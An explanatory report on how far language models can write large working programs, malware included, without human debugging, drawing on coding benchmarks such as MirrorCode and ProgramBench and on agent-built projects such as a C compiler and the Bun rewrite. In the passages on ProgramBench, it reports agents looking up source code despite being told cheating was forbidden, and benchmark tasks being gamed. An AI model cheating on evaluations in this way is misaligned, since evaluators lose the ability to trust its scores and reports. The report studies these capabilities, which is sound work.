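# How far language models can write large working malicious code without human debugging

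## What counts as a large working program written without human help?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Source code is text, so these models can also write programs, and they now mostly do so inside software that lets them run and correct their code. Much of what they write is ordinary, such as websites, business tools and games, but some is malicious code, or malware, which is software made to damage, spy on or take control of computers without their owners' consent, or to extort those owners. How far a model can get in writing a large malicious program on its own, with nobody repairing the code, depends a good deal on how "large", "working" and "on its own" are defined.

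People use the phrase "AI malware" for several different things. A criminal may have a model write a malicious program, which then runs like any other. The best documented large case is VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux systems. Other malware calls a model while it is running and acts on the replies. Google Cloud describes one such program, PROMPTSPY, as part of a shift towards autonomous attacks, and SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* presents another, MalTerminal, as possibly the earliest known. A third kind is conventional malware that has "ChatGPT" in its filename and uses the name only as bait. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) counts all of these in one collection. The categories can overlap, since a model can write malware that also calls a model. Only code that a model wrote is relevant to the question of authorship, whatever that code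 does when it runs.

### Tokens, agents and scaffolds

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Providers charge for both input and output tokens, and the output includes "reasoning" tokens, which the model uses to work through a problem before it answers. Code divides into tokens somewhat differently from English, but if a line of forty characters comes to ten tokens, a program of 50,000 lines is half a million tokens, not counting what the model read or the attempts it discarded.

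On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model in a loop with software that can act on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a command. The software runs any command the model requests, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. One user request can involve hundreds of commands, and the conversation may outgrow the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from there.

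Debugging happens inside this loop. The model writes a file and runs it, and if an error message comes back, it changes the code and tries again. The programmer Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that, for harder faults, the model can use its reasoning to trace function calls back to the likely source. Elsewhere, Willison (2025) rightly calls coding agents brute-force tools. So "no human debugging" usually means that a model did the debugging, often over many attempts, and not that the program worked the first time.

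The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop itself. The difference rarely matters to an outsider, but the scaffold's contribution does. Anthropic points out that an agent's results come from the model and its scaffold together, and a good scaffold may reflect a fair amount of its builders' skill.

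### Five levels of "working"

Take a small program that should print a sorted list of the files in a folder. Someone might call it working at any of these points:

1. It parses. The text obeys the grammar of the programming language. One missing bracket is enough to fail.
2. It compiles. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute, accepts the program. Grammatical code can still fail here, for instance by calling a function that exists nowhere.
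3. It runs. The program starts and finishes without crashing, even if the folder is empty.
4. It does what the specification asks. The list is complete and sorted, including for folders that nobody tried during development.
5. It does so in the place where people use it, with that computer's operating system, permissions, files and network.

Python and similar languages have no compiling step that checks names in this way, so a reference to something undefined may cause an error only when the program reaches that line. The fifth level is unusual for malware because malware runs on somebody else's computer, which the author usually cannot inspect and which may have defences. Unit 42 therefore treats creating a malicious sample and deploying it successfully as two separate problems.

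The levels are easy to confuse, and the second is the easiest to measure. Two studies of ordinary software show that the second can be a poor proxy for the fourth.

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) measured how much compiler feedback helps models write programs that compile. They gave 699 small C tasks from RosettaCode, a public collection of programming exercises, to 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size). Each model first had a single attempt without tools. Then, whenever the compiler rejected a program, the researchers gave the model its code and the error message and let it try again, for up to five attempts in all. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model. For Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, it rose from 18.0%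 to 97.4%. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, syntax errors fell by about 75% and undefined references by 87%. Compiler messages for both kinds of error identify fairly exactly what needs repair.

However, a compiler does not check whether a program does its job, such as sorting a list correctly. When the researchers checked three of the tasks by hand, 12 of 48 programs were correct without the compiler and 16 of 48 with it. Wrong programs fell further, from 26 to 14, so most of the improvement was in programs that became partly right. With the compiler's help, 99.9% of Llama 3.3 70B's programs compiled, but it got only one of the three hand-checked tasks fully right. Three tasks are too few to say how much function improved (Qwen 3 4B went from one correct to three), and the comparison favours the loop because it allowed five attempts instead of one. But the gap between compiling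 and working correctly is large. This is to be expected, because the loop stopped as soon as a program compiled, whether or not it worked.

Compile rate can mislead in the other direction as well. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, asked three small open models to repair security holes in 203 C and C++ functions that had come out of larger projects. On 70 of these functions they doubled the length of answer the models could give, from 256 to 512 tokens. The share of answers that broke off midway dropped from between 33% and 48% to between 16% and 18%, which is a plain improvement. The share that compiled rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. (The answers also moved closer to the human repair on an automatic similarity score, though an untouched copy of the faulty function beat every model on that score.)

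Most of the explanation lies outside the models. About 44% of the compile failures came from missing project context, where the function used types and helpers defined only in its original project. Malformed code from the model caused 18% to 19%. When Nepal and colleagues switched the compiler to an older version of the C standard without changing the repairs, the compile rate rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. The models in both studies are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and Nepal's team ran none of the repaired code. But the effect of the compiler setting does not depend on the models' ability, so a statement that code "compiles" is incomplete without details of where and how it was compiled.

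### Four kinds of human work

"Without human help" also needs a careful definition, because a person can do much of the work without writing or editing any code. It helps to consider human involvement in specification, testing, debugging and integration separately.

Specification is deciding what the program must do, in enough detail that someone could check the result. This is difficult because, as Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how to treat unusual cases. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the test checked only one location. Experiments on unattended agents generally provide the specification in advance. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 successive requests on real open-source projects. The specifications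 for one chain are roughly 12,000 words long, for changes of about 8,000 lines. A model wrote them, but it worked from tests that the projects' human developers had written.

Testing checks whether a program meets its specification. Agents write and run their own tests, but they are worse at this than their fluency suggests. In the BOBA experiments, models were right 53% of the time when judging whether finished code was correct. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agents' own tests with hidden ones as the agents built software features in successive stages. When an agent finished with its own tests passing, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.4% across all stages.

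Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a failure. It requires a signal that something has failed, and a person who supplies that signal is helping even if they never open a file. Wang and colleagues grade this help by how much the user tells the model. At the most generous level, the user explains how to fix a failed stage. With less help, the user points out the wrong behaviour, or says only whether the stage passed. At the last level, the user provides the next specification without commenting on earlier work. A report that "nobody debugged the code" could be true at every level except the first. Even a bare message that verification had failed, with one chance to repair after each failed request, raised the share of chains that Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed from 51% to 59%.

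Integration is making separately written parts work with one another and with their surroundings. The missing project context in Nepal's study is an integration problem that the researchers created by taking functions out of their projects. Integration problems also arise when agents have access to the whole project. In FeatureArc, 228 stages failed because the agent's code would not compile together with the hidden tests. About 61% of those cases were mismatched interfaces (a missing name, a wrong type, or a duplicate declaration). The specifications had included many of the missing names.

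### Why size matters, and why lines do not measure it

A larger program has more parts that must work together. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs in a well-built program never interact, but the number that do still tends to grow. Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets 20 in a row right about 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar drop. Their agents completed 95% of single requests, but only 39% of 20-request chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The completion rate for chains rises to 51% if it includes those where the agent had repaired the damage by the end.

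Each step builds on the last, so the steps are not independent. In FeatureArc, the agents' new code passed its tests 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. Agents correctly finished 44.4% of features with two stages and 1.5% of those with five or more.

Some of the damage comes from regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software, comparing an agent's repair with a developer's. Each had to make a small scheduling library run under Python 3. The developer defined the outdated names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and for the next change. Later additions to the library relied on the file-wide definition, and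 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the new request.

It is less clear how common regressions are. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that they become more frequent as maintenance goes on. In BOBA, a later request broke a passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues call regression uncommon in FeatureArc and put it at 7.3% among runs in which the new behaviour had passed its tests at every stage. The two figures are not directly comparable, because FeatureArc's leaves out every run that had already gone wrong, and its features average 3.6 stages against BOBA's 20 requests. Both studies find that an error left in place makes later work fail much more often.

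Size is therefore a real test of ability, but a line count is an unreliable measure of it because it includes lines that do nothing. When Nepal's team fed compiler errors back to a small model over three rounds, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the newly compiling answers had replaced the function with an empty placeholder. In one case, a model had wrapped part of the function in a directive that tells the compiler to skip it, so those lines remained in the file but had no effect. The count also depends on whether tests are included. The reference solutions in FeatureArc have a median of 426 lines of program and 416 lines of tests per stage, so a total that includes tests can be about double one that leaves them out. More text does not always add more function, either. In the scheduling library, one definition at the top of the file did work that the agent's scattered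 edits did not.

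## How large a program can a model write with nobody stepping in?

In most coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, the model repairs an existing project or adds one feature to it. Two benchmarks from 2026 require it to write a whole program. Both use ordinary software. To avoid vague specifications, their designers took an existing program, hid its source code, and asked the model to write another that behaves the same. The model can run the original, which testers call an oracle, to see what its own program should do with a given input.

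### MirrorCode

The research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and launched the full benchmark in June 2026. *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. For each one, the agent receives the documentation, some sample tests and a copy of the original that it can run with any arguments but cannot read. It has no access to the source code or the internet, so it cannot look up the original or download a library to do part of the work.

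The scaffold is simple. The agent can run commands, edit files and check its code against the sample tests any number of times without ending the attempt. The scaffold condenses conversations that grow too long, as Codex does. No person helps at any point.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and on average the agent never sees 34% of them. Without these held-out tests, an agent could pass by storing the expected answers in a table instead of writing a real program. Epoch AI also moves the finished code to a separate environment that does not contain the original program, so the new one can't call it and return its answers. As a further check, the researchers explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current scaffold.

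A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, and to pass a test it must print exactly the same text as the original, error messages included. Gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, took 14 hours and $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a command for changing date annotations. Most users would never notice the failure, but gotree still counts as unsolved.

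The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports initial solve rates on the benchmark of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When a model failed, it typically still passed 90% or more of the tests. Epoch AI believes the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

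The MirrorCode paper also reports, in passages quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. These figures look better than the solve rates because they count only the best run on each program, while a solve rate measures how often a given model succeeds. The solve rate is the better guide to unattended work, because someone with ten attempts, one of them perfect, still needs a reliable way to tell which one it is.

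The largest success that Clark names is Opus 4.7's reimplementation of pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple. It is less clear how far this result extends to other big programs. MirrorCode sorts its targets into Small, Medium and Large groups, and The Decoder reports that no model solved anything in the Large group. Both reports can be true if pkl is in the Medium group, or if the paper calls pkl a success in the same looser sense that it uses for gotree. The hardest target was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Models also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

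Line counts are again an unreliable measure of program size. Another target, qsv_select, is counted at 87,000 lines, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a data table. The count probably covers the whole qsv toolkit, of which this is one command. All these figures are also for the human-written originals, and a model may reproduce the same behaviour in far fewer lines.

Epoch AI now maintains a leaderboard for MirrorCode, but its scores are not comparable with those in the paper because the test conditions differ. The paper covered all 25 programs. For the Small and Medium groups it used six programming languages and allowed a billion tokens per attempt, and it set no time limit. The leaderboard drops the Small group and keeps the other 15 programs. A model must write each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada (which has much less public code), and gets three attempts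 at each of the 30 tasks. Each attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and take up to seven days.

Of these changes, the larger token budget should raise scores on the Medium programs. The time limit can only lower scores, and it would have cut short the 19-day run in The Decoder's headline. Dropping the Small programs probably has the largest effect. A model that solved all ten Small programs and four of the other fifteen would score 56% on the full set but 27% on the leaderboard's set. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

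### ProgramBench

MirrorCode covers only 25 programs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), published in May by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, applies the same idea to 200. These range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. The agent again receives a runnable original and its documentation, with no source code and no internet. It may write in any language and organise the program however it likes, but it gets no sample tests.

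Writing tests for 200 programs by hand would take a very long time, so the researchers had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate them through a kind of fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching what it does. The agent read each program's source code, documentation and existing tests, then ran the program on different inputs and turned the results into tests. It measured how much of the source code the tests ran and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. A separate check flagged tests that were too easy, such as those that only checked whether the program exited normally. The researchers also threw out any test that a dummy program could pass. This left almost 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

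In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the tests written by the projects' own developers. Coverage was lower for some of the largest programs, such as FFmpeg at 46.7%. A rebuilt program could therefore pass every test and still differ from the original in code that the tests never ran. Yang and colleagues likewise say that the tests can prove a program wrong but cannot prove it right.

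On the other hand, some tests may be unfairly hard. The agent that wrote them could read the source code, but the agent taking them cannot, so a test could depend on obscure behaviour that nobody would think to try without seeing the code. The researchers checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option, but tests could still depend on odd combinations of documented ones. Later models have passed every test on dozens of tasks, so the problem cannot affect every task, but it may explain some of the remaining failures.

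In ProgramBench, a task is "resolved" if the new program passes all the tests, and "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95%. In May, none of the nine models resolved any task. Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3% of tasks, the highest share, and six models almost resolved none.

At about the same time, the same model led both benchmarks, with 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench. Several differences probably explain the gap, though no experiment has separated their effects. ProgramBench includes much larger programs and has tighter limits, at 1,000 steps and six hours per attempt. The models seldom reached those limits, and in 98.1% of attempts the model ended the work itself. GPT 5.4 typically ran just 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go. MirrorCode's sample tests probably help a great deal, because a failing test shows the agent that its program still needs work. In ProgramBench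 the agent has to find its own mistakes by comparing its program with the original, and the May models often stopped before doing much of that.

Scores rose quickly after that. Within a week of the paper, Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had resolved the first task. It did so at two different settings for how much the model reasons, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. The testing company Vals AI has since run many newer models on the 200 tasks, with the same scaffold, step limit and time limit as the original researchers. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives these results for five leading models as of 19 November:

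| Model | Tasks resolved (all tests passed) | Tasks almost resolved (at least 95%) | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 (19%) | 127 (63.5%) | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (18.5%) | 130 (65%) | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (5.5%) | 100 (50%) | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 (3%) | 92 (46%) | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 (2.5%) | 82 (41%) | 83.7% |

The best almost-resolved rate therefore rose from 3% to 65% in a little over six months, and the best resolved rate from 0% to 19%. Opus 4.7 still resolves nothing in Vals AI's run, which suggests the gain comes from better models and not from a change in the testing. Much of the gain in resolved tasks is recent, since Opus 5 resolved 3% and Opus 5.5 resolved 18.5%. Small differences lower in the ranking mean little because half a percentage point is a single task.

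Some of the scores behind this trend may be too low or too high. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organisations tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Early Fable 5 scores may therefore understate what the model can do. Snorkel AI (2026), which makes another coding benchmark, mentions that the ProgramBench team has described agents gaming the tasks even with the internet blocked. This could inflate some scores, but cheating is unlikely to explain most of such a large and widespread improvement.

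The difference between the two middle columns of the table matters a lot for unattended work. The median program has 770 tests, so it can fail 38 of them and still count as almost resolved. Some of those failures will be trivial, like the date annotation in gotree, but Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Fable 5.2 submitted 89 programs as finished that passed more than 95% of their tests but not all of them. Without the hidden tests, a user would have to discover the faults by using the program.

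The last column shows how little an average can reveal about this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 2.4 percentage points in the share of tests passed, yet Fable 5.2 resolved more than three times as many tasks. The leading models now commonly get most of a program right, and they differ mainly in how often they get the rest right.

ProgramBench also shows how much code the models write. Yang and colleagues took 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests and compared them with the original programs. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 85% were shorter than the program they imitated. Most had three files or fewer. Opus 4.7's versions had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the human-written ones.

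The models' programs are shorter partly because a model that has to match only the visible behaviour can leave out code that doesn't affect it. Python, the models' most common choice, also usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust. Some of the difference must come from missing features, since a program could fail a quarter of its tests and still be included in the comparison. These models date from May, and newer ones may write more. A model that reimplemented a 61,000-line program didn't necessarily write 61,000 lines. Agents can write programs that long, though, and a team of them at Anthropic wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. The two benchmarks measure how much behaviour a model can reproduce correctly, which is more informative than length.

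### Do the models remember the originals?

Both benchmarks use open-source programs as targets, so the models were very likely trained on the source code. A model might therefore score well by reproducing memorized code, and do much worse on a program that nobody has written yet.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they relied mainly on recall. The screen can still miss some memorisation, because a model that can't recite a program's code may remember how its programmers divided up the problem or which awkward cases they had to handle. Epoch AI accepts that memory may contribute to the scores, but expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code.

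The solutions in ProgramBench do not look like copies of the original programs. In half of all runs, the model chose a different programming language from the original's, and even the better solutions had far fewer functions and files. Yang and colleagues also forced the models to use a different language, expecting this to make remembered code less useful. The two strongest Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, did noticeably worse. All three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the rest barely changed.

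The drop for the Claude models may mean that they had been relying on memory, but it would also occur if the original program's language suited the task better. Blocking memory cannot explain the GPT models' improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor at choosing a language, so a forced change sometimes moves them to one they handle better. The share of runs that ended up in Python did rise, from 36% to 51%. A model that remembers how a C program works can still use that knowledge in Python, so the experiment tests little beyond verbatim recall.

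What the models did with an internet connection is also suggestive. Yang and colleagues gave four of them open access while telling them that cheating was forbidden. A panel of nine model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. An agent that already had the code in memory would have less reason to go looking for it. (The judges disagreed with one another on about half of the tasks for these models, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

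Ofir Press, another of ProgramBench's creators, points out that scores on such benchmarks start near zero, which would not happen if models had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). This is a good argument against simple recitation, because the programs' source code had been public for years when no model in the May paper resolved a single task. It is a weaker argument against the idea that memorisation helps a more capable model, which might make better use of partly memorised code than earlier models could.

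The near-zero scores in May also don't rule out the possibility that training on similar tasks raised the scores in November. Yang and colleagues note that their method for making tasks could also produce training data. A developer could turn thousands of other open-source programs into similar exercises and train a model on them. This would not be cheating, and the model would really be better at rebuilding programs from their behaviour, but the improvement might not extend fully to other kinds of programming. There is no public evidence of how much of the rise came from such training.

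The worry only partly applies to software with no original to copy. Most new programs consist largely of familiar parts, such as code for reading files, parsing text and storing records, and a model's memory of how others wrote those parts is as useful in a new program as in a copy. These scores are probably too optimistic for programs that need something public code does not contain.

### An original to copy

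Another objection, from a reader's comment beneath Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that MirrorCode is an ideal setup for language models because they can check any question of behaviour against the original program. The commenter adds that most of the targets are collections of separate, standard functions with little overall design, so a model can work through them one at a time.

The point about the oracle is correct. Epoch AI itself says that the original program, the documentation and the sample tests together form a precise specification, which real projects rarely have. Two of the four kinds of human work, specification and testing, are therefore largely done before the agent starts. The specification cannot be ambiguous, because the original does one definite thing in every case, and testing only requires running both programs and comparing what they print. An agent that can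 compare outputs also doesn't have to judge finished code unaided, which Cuadron and Gupta's models did badly.

Using an oracle still takes some skill. The agent has to decide which queries to make, which Yang and colleagues compare to a developer questioning a product manager. The four models they examined closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program. Clark thinks this ability to work out an unfamiliar program from the outside may matter more than the coding. The oracle also doesn't show how to build the program, so the agent must devise the internal structure.

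The claim that the targets are just collections of functions is only partly convincing. It fits gotree, which has about 40 commands, fairly well, but it does not fit pkl, because a language's features have to work together. Ruff, on which models did worst, is largely a long list of separate rules for checking code. A very long list of easy items is still hard to complete under a 100% standard. If a model gets each of 500 independent rules right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right in only about 61% of attempts.

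Matching an original program exactly is also a stricter standard than most new software has to meet. When there is no original, the exact wording of an error message rarely matters, and a program that would fail 5% of ProgramBench's tests might still be usable. The benchmarks therefore make building a new program look easier in one respect and harder in another, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

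When there is no original program to check against, a person must either write a detailed specification and good tests, which takes skill, or leave the agent to guess what they want and check its own guesses. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to this situation, since their agents worked from written specifications without a finished program. Those agents almost never got a feature with five or more stages fully right. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with MirrorCode or ProgramBench, but the results are a reason not to assume a 65% almost-resolved rate for programs that exist only as a description.

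Both benchmarks also cover only command-line programs that take input, print output and stop, and the agent can use the environment they run in throughout the work. ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could be many times slower than the original and still pass. Most malware has to work on computers its author has never seen, often for weeks at a time, and neither benchmark tests this.

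## What do people still do when agents write the code?

MirrorCode and ProgramBench give agents a finished program to copy, which most people who want a large program do not have. Several accounts from 2026, all about ordinary software, describe the work these people still do.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

The most detailed account is *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. It describes how 16 agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. A compiler is a demanding test because its parts depend closely on one another. If it misreads one line of C, the program it produces may crash much later, in a place unrelated to that line.

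The short specification required the compiler to work without outside libraries, be compatible with GCC (a widely used free compiler), compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. Carlini made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families, with some help from GCC on one of them. It also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

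No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code, picked what seemed the most obvious next problem, and merged its work with the other agents' changes. These changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves. When an agent finished, the scaffold started a new session, for a total of nearly 2,000. A few agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

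Carlini wrote none of the compiler. Most of the human effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback that the agents received.

The tests mattered so much because an unattended agent has little else to judge its progress by. It works until the tests pass, so if a test accepts the wrong output, the agent has no reason to fix the error. Carlini concluded that the checker had to be nearly perfect. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build real open-source packages with the new compiler, and watched for the agents' mistakes so he could write tests to catch them. Good tests are easier to assemble for a C compiler than for most programs, since test suites already exist and there are plenty of C programs that should compile.

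Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents' limits, which took more knowledge of how agents go wrong than of compilers. Thousands of lines of test output would have crowded the agents' context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and could spend hours running tests without fixing anything, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it recognise a regression, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

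Near the end of the project, the agents started frequently breaking existing features when they added new ones, probably because there was by then much more to break. Carlini set up a system that tested every change and enforced stricter rules against breaking existing code. This helped, but new features and repairs were still breaking working code when the project stopped.

The agents could no longer divide the work when they reached the Linux kernel. Earlier, each agent had taken one of hundreds of separate failing tests, and once the compiler passed 99% of them, each had tried to compile a different open-source project. The kernel was a single enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

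Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed down where the fault lay. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and finding those pairs took further testing.

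Carlini fixed a problem in how the agents worked, though nobody debugged the compiler's code by hand. The agents could fix the bug they were stuck on, but a person had to see why fixing it didn't lead to progress and know that an existing compiler could be used to divide the task.

Several parts of the compiler remained unfinished:

- It could not produce small enough code for the 16-bit mode in which x86 processors start up. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Carlini describes this as cheating.
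- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, still had bugs. Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration.
- It failed to build some projects, so it could not simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations switched on and all of GCC's switched off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but well below the standard of an expert.

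Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and did not fully succeed, but the list probably reflects the limits of Opus 4.6 more than those of late-2026 models. Opus 4.5, the model before it, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

### Bigger projects since then

Agents have since written much larger programs. The best documented is the new version of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Agents rewrote it from Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, discloses in the project's own account, Bun (2026), that Anthropic owns Bun and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting.

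*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that up to 64 copies of Claude working at once ported about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, in a change that added more than a million lines. One agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections. The new code passed Bun's existing test suite on six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped, before the team adopted it on 14 May. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three developers about a year.

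Getting from there to a release took much longer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that, as of 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and open pull requests (proposed changes not yet accepted or rejected) from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists promised release dates that passed between early July and mid-August. The new version was out by early September, after agents had kept fixing bugs and running tests for months, according to *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

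Bun's tests were good enough for agents to write a million lines in 11 days, but the release still took more than three further months. Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics of the rewrite, and other changes in the same release may have caused some of the delay. But the team also found 19 regressions that the existing test suite had evidently missed.

Repairs took up much of the work in another large project. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch's study of ArtCraft, a set of apps that imitate commercial software such as Adobe's Creative Suite. A small team started the apps with agents, and hundreds of outside contributors then joined. Within six weeks, the first seven apps averaged about half a million lines each, including tests. Between 30% and 40% of the recorded changes and pull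 requests were bug fixes. It is unclear from the study whether people or agents made those fixes, so the figure doesn't show how much of the repair work people did.

Most of these projects had existing software to copy. Bun had its own earlier version, ArtCraft had the commercial programs, and the compiler had GCC. GitHub also had an existing version to copy when it recently converted the software behind its Copilot agent into about 800,000 lines of Rust, one of the large rewrites listed in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

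DrawSolve is closer to a new program. It takes a sketch of an engineering problem and works out the physics, and a mechanical engineer built it with agents over five months. According to Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026), it has more than 300,000 lines of code and a test suite about three-quarters as large. The agents needed constant correction on the new core logic. They tended to work around bugs by adding complexity instead of finding the cause, and sometimes designed elaborate schemes without checking that the necessary data existed. The engineer worked 100-hour weeks, more than 2,000 hours in total. That is very fast for a program of this size, but the agents were far from working alone. This is one person's account, and someone with more software experience might have needed less time.

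### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to read, repair or extend. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure this with FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. Its graders use hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the list covers correct behaviour, regressions, style and the project's conventions.

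Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a harder version of FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in the previous version. The instructions also omit more detail. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a good solution fixes both. Cognition considers models very good at following long, careful specifications, and wanted to test whether they can work out what a user would want without such specifications.

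Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other change earns a share of the marks. An average of 49.1% could therefore come from a few excellent changes or from many mediocre ones, and it is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

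Cognition's reviews also often found subtle faults in the developers' own code, even though the projects had accepted it. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the accepted change. A score below 100% therefore partly reflects how strict the grading is.

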